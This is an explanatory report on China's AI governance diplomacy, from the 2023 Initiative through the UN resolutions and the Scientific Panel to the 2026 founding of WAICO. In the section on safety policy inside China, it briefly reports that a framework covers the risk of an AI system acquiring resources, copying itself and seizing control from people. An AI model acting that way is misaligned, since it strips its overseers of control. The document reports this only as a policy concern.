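# China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the World AI Cooperation Organization

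## The 2023 Initiative and its path to the United Nations, 2023–2024

The Chinese government issued the Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative), a statement of principles on how states should develop and regulate artificial intelligence, in October 2023. It was the first step in a programme that led, through the United Nations, to a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine states signed WAICO's founding agreement in July 2026. China has argued in nearly every text along the way that the UN is the right place to govern AI, and that developing countries have too small a share in both the technology and its rules.

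In 2023 most international rule-making on AI took place outside the UN. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies, had adopted AI principles in 2019. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), founded in 2020, admitted states that committed to human rights and democratic values. By 2023 it had 29 members, including a few developing countries such as India, Brazil and Senegal. In May 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced democracies, launched its Hiroshima process, which produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build the most advanced models. China belonged to none of these bodies, and neither did most of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert panel that the Secretary-General appointed in 2023, later counted 118 countries,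 most of them in the Global South, that took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN.

China took part in some of these efforts. In 2019 it joined the rest of the G20 in endorsing AI principles drawn from the OECD's. It also attended the United Kingdom's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and signed the summit's declaration on the risks of frontier AI along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories included Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria, making them a broader group than the G7, though the British government chose whom to invite.

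Xi Jinping had announced the Initiative two weeks earlier at the third Belt and Road Forum, the summit for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, dates the announcement to his keynote speech of 18 October. Five days later, China's ambassador to the United Nations sent the text to the Secretary-General in a letter, which the UN circulated as *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

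### What the Initiative asks of states

The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) has three introductory paragraphs and eleven recommendations. Much of its content had appeared five months earlier in *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), which asked for AI that stays under human control, a "people-centered approach", and an end to "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' technology. The October text added open-source AI, military AI, help for developing countries in governing AI, and the idea of an international institution.

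On sovereignty, China asks states to obey the laws of any country to which they supply AI products and services. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". The requirement to obey local laws would give an importing government a say over foreign systems on its territory. It would cover censorship laws as well as privacy laws, since China sets no test for which national laws states must obey.

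The Initiative's most pointed paragraph is on equal rights. It says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have the same right to develop and use AI, and that states should share knowledge and release AI technologies to the public under open-source terms. China also opposes drawing ideological lines, forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI, and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Critics at the UN usually use "unilateral coercive measures" to mean sanctions and trade restrictions that one state imposes without Security Council approval. China names no country, but the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi spoke. The complaint about groups and ideology would fit a body like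 GPAI, which has a democratic condition for entry.

China wants states to develop laws protecting privacy and data security, and condemns the theft, leaking and illegal collection of personal information. It says developers should avoid bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender in collecting data and designing algorithms. It also wants states to write ethical guidelines, set up ethical review of science and technology, and define who is accountable for what. Another paragraph of the Initiative covers risk-based testing and human control of AI. China asks countries, especially major ones, to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" toward military uses of AI, but does not define "prudent".

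The last recommendation concerns the UN and is worded cautiously. China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI", but does not propose a treaty or describe the institution's powers. In the same paragraph, China asks for more representation of developing countries, "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules", and assistance to close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it.

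The Initiative does not bind China or the states that welcomed it. It is one government's declaration of what "should" be done, with no signatories, deadlines, funds or body to check compliance. In practice, it gave Chinese diplomats a set of positions from which they could draft texts for others to adopt.

### Why the UN, and why "development"

Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has one vote. The Group of 77, a caucus of developing countries that commonly negotiates together with China, has more than 130 members, about two thirds of the total. China has no seat in the OECD or the G7, and neither do most of the group's members. Moving AI governance to the UN therefore gives China a forum where it has many likely partners and where nobody can make democratic government a condition of entry. For small or poor states, the UN is often the only forum on the subject where they can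 have a seat.

In its May 2023 paper, China also called the right to development "the primary and basic human right" and treated the abuse of sanctions against another state's digital economy as a possible human rights violation. If one accepts that ranking, the chip controls that Washington defends on security grounds are unjust to the country that cannot buy the chips, and criticism of how a government treats online speech is interference in its domestic affairs.

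Poorer states have more practical reasons to like the framing. In *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, Uganda's deputy ambassador, Kwoba (2024), asked in February 2024 for equal participation of all countries in decisions on AI governance, a leading role for the UN, technology transfer on favourable terms, and an end to technological monopoly and unilateral trade measures. These requests are close to the Initiative's demands. In *At UN, China seeks greater state control over internet*, a report based on internal negotiating documents, Lynch (2024) found that such support reflected a strong fear of missing out on AI and strong resentment of American sanctions. Fernando Marani of New York University told Lynch that China's language was "music to the ears of the global south".

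The interests of China and other developing countries overlap but are not the same. At a UN consultation in April 2024, the Group of 77 objected that the first draft of a UN agreement on digital cooperation put too many conditions on technology transfer, such as "voluntary" and "mutually agreed terms". The Group held that these went beyond the 2030 Agenda, the UN's 2015 development plan. Digital Watch's machine-generated transcript, *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), records the objection. Yet the resolution that China brought to the General Assembly that summer uses the phrase "on mutually agreed terms" twice. The Group was also wary of new UN bodies, partly because of their cost when the UN was short of cash, whereas China had declared itself open to a new institution. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Basu (2026)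 expects developing countries to keep dealing with China, the EU and the United States at once, and notes that many of them see value in both human rights safeguards and China's state-centred approach.

UN General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations. They can establish which terms governments regard as normal and can assign work to UN staff, but they cannot lift an export control or oblige China to share a model.

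### Resolution 78/311 and its American counterpart

On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first on AI, which the United States had led and China co-sponsored. By May China was circulating its own draft. Lynch, who saw it, reported that it applied "sovereign equality" and "non-interference in internal affairs" to AI, expressed "deep concern" about unilateral coercive measures, and did not mention human rights. It would have given the UN a central role in shaping a framework for AI capacity-building, meaning help for countries to acquire the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. American and European delegations called the draft unbalanced, and the Americans added that they would oppose any language challenging their right to impose sanctions. China had hoped for a vote in May but had to keep negotiating.

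The version that the Assembly adopted on 1 July, UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), mentions human rights in five places, including a statement that states must respect them. It drops the words "sovereign equality" and "non-interference". It also replaces the passage on sanctions with a note of concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI development, which Beijing can apply to chip controls and Washington can regard as irrelevant to them. The UN's "central and coordinating role" now refers to international development cooperation in general. China had also proposed that states scale up open-source AI; the Assembly encourages them to weigh its benefits and risks when they do. All these changes came before China formally submitted the text, since the 25 June draft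 printed by the UN General Assembly already has the compromise wording.

Most of the resolution concerns help for developing countries. The Assembly encourages states, especially developed ones, to expand training, technical assistance, joint research laboratories and capacity-building centres. It also encourages more financing, but does not specify an amount or who should pay. It asks UN agencies to offer tailored assistance, and asks all concerned to remove barriers for women, people with disabilities, Indigenous Peoples and others whom AI's benefits may not reach. Its only concrete order is for the Secretary-General to report to the Assembly's eightieth session, within existing resources, on the particular difficulties of developing countries.

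The concessions brought wide support. Twenty-eight states submitted the draft, none of them a member of the G7 or the EU. By the time of adoption, the UN General Assembly listed 143 sponsors, including the United States and every other G7 country, though not India. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The wide sponsorship is weaker evidence of agreement than it may appear, because a government gives up almost nothing by sponsoring a non-binding text about training and connectivity. Bloomberg (2024) called the result "largely symbolic".

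China's resolution is narrower than the American one, and less opposed to it than accounts of the two countries' rivalry imply. The draft that the United States submitted in March, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), opens its operative part with a resolve to bridge the AI divide between and within countries, and China's resolution opens with nearly the same words. Both leave out military AI and promise technology transfer on mutually agreed terms. China's text also reaffirms the American one by name. Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were among the first sponsors of both.

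The American text covers in much more detail how governments and companies should manage AI, including risk assessment before and after deployment, channels for reporting incidents, labels for AI-generated content, and copyright safeguards. It also contains a request, absent from the Chinese resolution, that states refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law. The Chinese resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" across the life of AI systems. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* recounts that on the day of adoption China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its positive role, then attacked a proposed American rule on investment in Chinese AI as incompatible with such an environment. According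 to Lynch, many other delegations had found the competition between the two countries tiresome because it seemed to prejudge a wider negotiation among all 193 UN members.

### From the Shanghai Declaration to the Group of Friends

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) opened in Shanghai on 4 July 2024, three days after the Assembly adopted the resolution. China has since released most of its texts on AI governance at this annual trade show and diplomatic meeting. TechNode's *Shanghai authorities call for reviewable and trustworthy AI tech* (2024) reported that Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, released a declaration there. The English version, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), uses "we" throughout but has no list of signatories, and closes with a hope for "positive responses" from governments and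 others.

The declaration's five parts deal with development, safety, governance, public participation and social well-being. The first and longest repeats the Initiative's equal right to develop AI and its duty to follow the laws of the receiving country, and adds respect for that country's religious and cultural traditions. The declaration also adds practical items, including fair distribution of AI infrastructure, lawful cross-border flow of data, joint work on datasets, and attention to jobs. It makes the UN the "main channel" of a global governance mechanism. It drops the Initiative's attacks on monopolies, coercive measures and ideological blocs, and keeps only a mild request to avoid technical barriers. The part on safety, the second longest, calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. The rest of the declaration is mostly an invitation to cooperate.

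Within two months of the resolution, China and the UN Secretariat held a first workshop on AI capacity-building in Shanghai, with participants from nearly 40 countries. On 25 September 2024, at a meeting at UN headquarters, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced an "AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All" in his speech *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (2024). This plan is separate from the broader Action Plan of July 2025. Wang promised ten actions in five areas: digital infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, training, data, and safety. He gave no budget, and he set a number and a date for only one action, to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries.

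In the same speech, Wang proposed a "group of friends" for AI capacity-building. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal group of states with a shared interest in a topic. It has no treaty and no decision-making power. China and Zambia chaired the first meeting on 3 December 2024, and Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* dates the group's formal establishment to that day. More than 80 countries sent representatives, including the United States, France and the United Kingdom, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. Attending did not commit a country to anything China had proposed.

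Later accounts sometimes reverse the sequence. Basu, for instance, writes that the Group of Friends submitted resolution 78/311, but the Assembly adopted it five months before the group existed. The resolution came first, followed by the Shanghai Declaration, the capacity-building plan and then the group. A summary of a UN side event at which China described its own efforts also puts the resolution before the plan and the plan before the group (United Nations, 2025). The order matters for judging the group's importance, because the resolution's 143 sponsors had agreed to a text that Western governments helped to rewrite, while the group was a Chinese and Zambian effort to carry out the resolution.

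### China in the Global Digital Compact negotiations

A wider negotiation took place at the same time over the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that covers internet access, data and human rights online as well as AI. Narayanan (2025), in *Global Digital Compact*, calls it the first truly multilateral instrument to cover digital governance comprehensively. The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led the talks and presented a first draft in April 2024. The draft included proposals for scientific assessment of AI, an international dialogue on governing it, and a fund for AI and other emerging technologies.

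In its opening statement, China aligned itself with the Group of 77 and praised the draft for recognising the UN's role and the need to close digital divides. It asked for more emphasis on the right to development and for opposition to unilateral coercive measures. The United States was more reserved about UN governance of AI. It wanted any recommendation for such governance to rest on rigorous analysis and avoid duplicating existing work, and it preferred to strengthen existing UN bodies.

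China's written amendments took a harder line. Lynch reported from a 76-page compilation that China wanted states to "urgently eliminate and prevent" online content that endangers national security or promotes separatism or extremism. It also wanted economic development recognised as the primary human right, and a commitment from states not to "politicize" human rights. With Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Syria, it proposed deleting a planned UN service that would advise governments on human rights and technology. Japan, which had questioned the need for new AI institutions, also wanted the service removed, while the United States was open to it. Several of the Chinese amendments repeat the May 2023 position paper almost word for word, including its sentences on coercive measures and on interference "under the excuse of protecting online human rights". China therefore held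 these positions before the Initiative, and the softer Shanghai Declaration did not replace them.

The revised draft that the two ambassadors circulated in early May left out many of the amendments. The Compact needed consensus, so China faced the same obstacle as with its own resolution. World leaders adopted the Compact in September 2024 at the UN's Summit of the Future, and it called for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. China took it up at once as part of its own programme. The notice for the December meeting of the Group of Friends, on UN Web TV's *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation*, lists the Compact, resolution 78/311 and the capacity-building plan as the texts that the group was to follow up.

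## The 2025 Action Plan, its safety provisions and the UN's new AI bodies

Premier Li Qiang released the Global AI Governance Action Plan (the Action Plan) at WAIC in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published America's AI Action Plan. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a notice from the American standards body ANSI, presents the Action Plan as a continuation of the 2023 Initiative. According to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance*, Li called for global rules that most countries could accept and proposed the organisation that became WAICO. The release was timed to the conference, so the three-day gap is weak evidence that one plan was a response to the other.

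The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) has 13 points. It is addressed to "all parties" and has no signatories, budget, deadlines or body in charge.

### What the 13 points cover

More than half of the points concern building AI and spreading its use. China wants faster construction of clean power, networks and data centres. It also wants unified standards for computing power and help for the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". It calls for wider use of AI in industry, farming and health care, with governments leading the way in public services and regularly assessing the safety of the systems they use. It favours lawful cross-border data flows, jointly built datasets and perhaps a global data-sharing platform, and proposes common efficiency standards for electricity and water.

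The point on open source goes into more detail than the Initiative did. It covers cross-border developer communities, shared technical documentation and safety guidelines for open-source projects. Unlike the Initiative, it limits the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources, and it leaves each government to decide what is sensitive.

Four points deal mainly with rules and institutions. China supports the established international standards bodies, treats the UN as the "main channel" for digital governance, and invites companies and think tanks to cooperate across borders. It also asks leading AI countries to set up joint laboratories, run training programmes and build platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments. A separate point covers AI safety.

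Only a few of these requests are concrete enough to check. The clearest is support for the "establishment and early operation" of two UN bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, both of which have since begun work. An outsider could also check whether anyone has written the energy and water standards, opened a platform for recognising safety assessments, or assessed public-sector systems regularly, though China does not define "regularly". The Action Plan proposes only to "explore" the data platform. China's capacity-building plan of September 2024 was easier to check because it gave a date for the workshops it promised.

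Like the Shanghai Declaration, the Action Plan omits the Initiative's sentence on military AI and its criticism of exclusive groups and coercive measures. China was still making that criticism at the UN two months later. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) urged states to resist "the overstretching of the national security concept" and to keep AI from becoming "an instrument of hegemony".

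China's ministries followed up at WAIC on 17 July 2026. The National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and other departments issued a cooperation plan covering eight areas, including data, computing power and open source, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). A second plan, prepared under the guidance of the industry ministry and others, calls for cooperation on AI ethics, risk management and governance skills, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*.

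### Dangerous AI in the three texts

China's three main texts from 2023 to 2025 each contain a passage on safety, and the passages share much of their vocabulary. The table compares them clause by clause.

| Subject | Initiative (2023) | Shanghai Declaration (2024) | Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Manage AI by tier and category | Base testing on risk levels, in light of national conditions | "Explore" management by tier and category |
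| Testing and evaluation | Promote a system based on risk levels | Encourage countries to establish one | Build one, and assess risks in time |
| Traceability | Developers should build AI that people can review, monitor and trace | Nearly the same, but without naming developers | "Explore" traceability systems for AI services |
| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | Human decision-making and supervision | "Controllability" only |
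| Terrorists and criminals | Named | Named | Not named; general reference to misuse and abuse |
| Emergency response | "Rapid and effective response" as an aim of risk management | None | Share information on threats and develop emergency response |
| Shared safety testing | Share best practices in general | Share policies and practices of testing and certification | Build platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments |
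| Loss of control | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Frontier AI | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Between 2023 and 2025, the wording on cooperation became more specific and the wording on control became weaker. The 2023 Ministry of Foreign Affairs text tells "R&D entities" to make AI more explainable and predictable and to keep it under human control, which is the plainest duty on developers in any of the three texts. The Action Plan calls for more research and greater interpretability (the ability to understand how a system reaches its outputs), but it assigns this work to a general "we". It also drops a sentence on using AI to prevent AI risks, which the other two texts include.

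The new items in 2025 are emergency response and mutual recognition. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's safety assessment instead of repeating it. Governments would first have to agree on what the tests measure and trust the laboratories that run them. China lists mutual recognition under capacity-building, as something leading AI countries should do to support developing ones. A state with no testing laboratory could benefit a lot, but it could also find itself admitting Chinese products based on Chinese tests.

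China signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which refers to frontier AI and includes a warning about "unintended issues of control", so leaving these terms out of its own texts was a choice. One likely reason is that very few countries have companies that build frontier models, and most of the states China addresses are still trying to get access to AI.

None of the three texts sets a threshold, such as a dangerous capability or an amount of computing power, above which a model needs extra safeguards. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and gives its developer additional duties. China's texts do not require a developer to test a model before release, report an accident or withdraw a system that fails. They also provide no way to verify compliance, so a government could endorse every clause without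 changing anything it does. The American-led UN resolution of 2024 and the G7's voluntary code are not enforceable either, although both describe the expected safeguards in more detail.

### Safety policy inside China

Chinese officials began using the Initiative at home almost immediately. In November 2023, Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, proposed it as a guiding framework for technical standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, then wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* expressly to implement the Initiative, and released it in September 2024.

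Chinese technical officials are much more explicit about extreme risks in the Framework than the country's diplomats are in their texts, which leave out loss of control. Version 1.0 already covered the use of AI to help make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that a future system might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, seven weeks after the Action Plan, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. It also proposed grading risks by a system's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use. The Framework is only guidance, however, and carries no penalty for companies that ignore it.

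Some of the Action Plan's other wording also has domestic roots. Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025, three months before emergency response appeared in the plan. The plan's provisions on testing and traceability have counterparts in binding Chinese rules. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out security assessments and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules show that China can impose duties on developers, but they mainly target content and social order, and a model that complies with them could still help someone design a pathogen.

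The China AI Safety and Development Association is weaker evidence of a safety regime. Chinese institutions presented it around the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as their counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had founded. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety. It gives foreign institutes someone to talk to in China, but it is not a regulator and cannot compel a company to hand over a model. The American centre for AI standards also depends on voluntary access. But it has agreements with five leading developers to evaluate models before deployment, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing and meeting summary for the Brookings Institution,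 a Washington think tank.

Sceptics can note that safety is one of 13 points, that China asks states only to "explore" tiered management and traceability, and that the domestic bodies that speak most clearly about catastrophe have the least power. Participants at the July 2026 Brookings meeting said Chinese policy was following the pattern of earlier information technologies, with rapid adoption at home and an offer of open partnership abroad.

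Xiao (2026), a vice dean at Tsinghua University, takes a more favourable view in *China's vision for global AI governance*, an article for the state broadcaster CGTN. Xiao sees a move from principles to practice, and there is some evidence of this in testing. In Geneva in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate large models. Tanner and colleagues also record that the main risk categories of the international safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law and have led to work on tracking those risks.

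The favourable reading is fairly well supported for ordinary product and content risks, where China has binding rules. For frontier models the sceptics have the better case, because neither the Action Plan nor the Framework obliges a developer to stop at any level of danger. Some Brookings participants thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they had evidence of artificial general intelligence, while others thought recent American actions and new frontier models had already begun to change the policymakers' position.

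### Negotiating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Global Digital Compact had called for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue without settling how they would work. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on those details, producing a paper of possible elements in February 2025 and a first full draft in March, according to the timeline in CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*.

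The main disputes were over who would choose the experts and how much say non-governmental groups would have. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), from a human rights organisation that followed the talks, welcomed a May draft that proposed an independent committee to help select the panel. The next draft gave states more influence over appointments and reduced the role of outside groups in the Dialogue to a single plenary segment. In June the Group of 77 and China still would not support the text. They wanted arrangements that prioritised helping developing countries write their own AI policies and laws, and they insisted that member states have primacy.

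This was a bloc position, so it does not show what China pressed for on its own, but it fits China's preference for a UN process run by governments and centred on capacity-building. The negotiators also limited the text to non-military AI, which Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records as an explicit clarification in the 24 June draft. This matches the scope of the Action Plan but not that of the Initiative.

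The United Nations' *Letter from the co-facilitators* (2025), dated 17 July, gave governments until the following afternoon to object to a fourth revision. The Action Plan, which supported both bodies, came out eight days after that deadline. The bodies' terms were nearly settled by then, so China's endorsement is weak evidence of who shaped them.

The General Assembly adopted the terms for the Panel and the Dialogue on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325. Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington explains that the Panel has 40 members from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, who serve for three years and publish an annual assessment of the evidence on AI. The Panel has no regulatory power. The Dialogue is a meeting where governments and others discuss policy, and it cannot bind them.

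At the Dialogue's launch in New York on 25 September, Ma welcomed the resolution as "a significant step forward". He set out five principles, including sovereign equality and "real actions", and promised that China would carry out the Compact and the 2024 resolution on capacity-building. His speech did not mention AI safety or the risk of accidents.

### The vote of February 2026

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended the 40 experts. The Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote, but the United States asked for one on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against, the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not record a vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial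 intelligence* reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia.

The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Her objection to regulation fits poorly with the Panel's job, which is to review research. It is stronger as a worry about later steps, because governments could use the Panel's findings to argue for UN rules.

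Countries could support the Panel without sharing China's view of it. The EU and Britain stressed scientific independence, and Britain asked the Panel's members to publish their procedures for writing reports and handling disagreement. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee's links with state institutions. China asked the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Its delegate was in effect trying to set priorities for a body that is supposed to follow the evidence, although such requests are ordinary at the UN.

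Two Chinese experts sit on the new UN bodies, according to United Nations in China. Members of the Panel serve in a personal capacity. However, *李乐成出席联合国首届人工智能治理全球对话* (2026), a report in the Chinese electronics-industry newspaper 中国电子报, describes a Chinese scientist from the Panel using the Geneva meeting to present China's achievements, governance experience and international contributions in AI. If the account is accurate, this is a small example of the problem Britain and the EU had in mind.

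### China at the Geneva meeting

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with representatives of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). China sent its minister of industry and information technology, Li Lecheng. The United States took part at working level, through a White House adviser who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

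Guterres opened the meeting by asking for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. The automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, also includes Li's speech, in which he made three proposals. Li repeated that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and offered to use the Group of Friends to help the Global South. He promoted open-source AI, crediting Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen with lowering costs. He cited the Action Plan on governance and called for a balance between development and safety. He mentioned unforeseen risks but did not take up frontier baselines or make any commitment on testing Chinese models.

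Jia Guide, China's ambassador in Geneva, made the link with trade clearer when he defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). This definition gives developing countries an argument for keeping their options open. It also defends the market for Chinese models wherever Washington wants governments to buy American ones.

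China's most concrete contribution that week was to a new UN-supported network of AI training and research centres, launched on 5 July. Representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed its cooperation framework, and a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai was a founding member and helped coordinate the work, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026) reports that China's deputy envoy, Shen Jian, asked at the launch for "more concrete and sustainable cooperation" on training and the use of the technology. Guterres also plans to propose a global fund for skills, data and computing power, but Li did not offer money for it.

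China's emphasis on capacity-building was close to what other governments wanted. In the consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The Panel's first report, which its co-chairs Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa presented in Geneva, supported both concerns. It put about 75 percent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and 15 percent in China, which leaves China far behind the United States but well ahead of the countries it often speaks for. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind.

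The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027. The Assembly has not yet authorised any later session, but the Panel's members serve until February 2029.

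## The founding of WAICO, July 2025 to December 2026

China proposed its own organisation, WAICO, in July 2025, while governments were settling the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Li Qiang made the proposal when he released the Action Plan, and suggested Shanghai for the headquarters. Ma Zhaoxu, the deputy foreign minister, said WAICO would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

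Xi Jinping made the proposal himself on 1 November 2025 at the summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies that includes the United States and Japan. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes this as the first time China's top leader had put the idea to a multilateral summit. Xi wanted WAICO to supply "public goods" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. The Agreement later listed all three among WAICO's functions. Six APEC members are known to have signed it.

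Representatives of 29 countries signed the Agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and Xi announced WAICO's establishment at the opening of WAIC the next day, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. Many governments at the conference did not sign. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations there.

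In 2023 China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on a new institution. WAICO instead came from a treaty that China invited other governments to sign. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement...* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is not a UN agency, and the General Assembly did not vote on its design.

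### The members

Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while diplomats posted to China signed for the other six, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table follows the list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which places Russia in Asia.

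| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
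| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 3 |

On 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua. He did not name them. One more state therefore seems to have signed between August and early November, but it is not clear which one.

None of the 37 is a member of the G7, the EU or the OECD, and India is not among them. Based on national figures, the group has about 40 percent of the world's population, and more than two fifths of those people live in China. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the group covers nearly half of the world's territory and population, which is generous on population.

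Chinese officials call every signatory a founding member. Under treaty law, however, a state that has signed but not ratified is bound only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. It owes no contributions and has no vote until it ratifies and the treaty enters into force.

### What the Agreement contains

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that Article 2 sets out four purposes: to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, to expand cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the AI divide, and to address AI risks collectively while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". Much of this language comes from China's earlier texts and from the two UN resolutions of 2024.

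Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions. WAICO is to:

- build a platform that matches supply and demand among members;
- improve cooperation on capacity-building;
- align and coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and promote interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together);
- strengthen scientific cooperation and encourage an open-source ecosystem;
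- promote global AI governance and convergence with the UN process;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

The first function is the most commercial. A member that needs, say, a crop-disease model or a data centre would use WAICO to find another member able to supply it. China has by far the largest AI industry of any signatory, so Chinese companies stand to gain most. Buyers could also gain if the platform lets them compare several offers.

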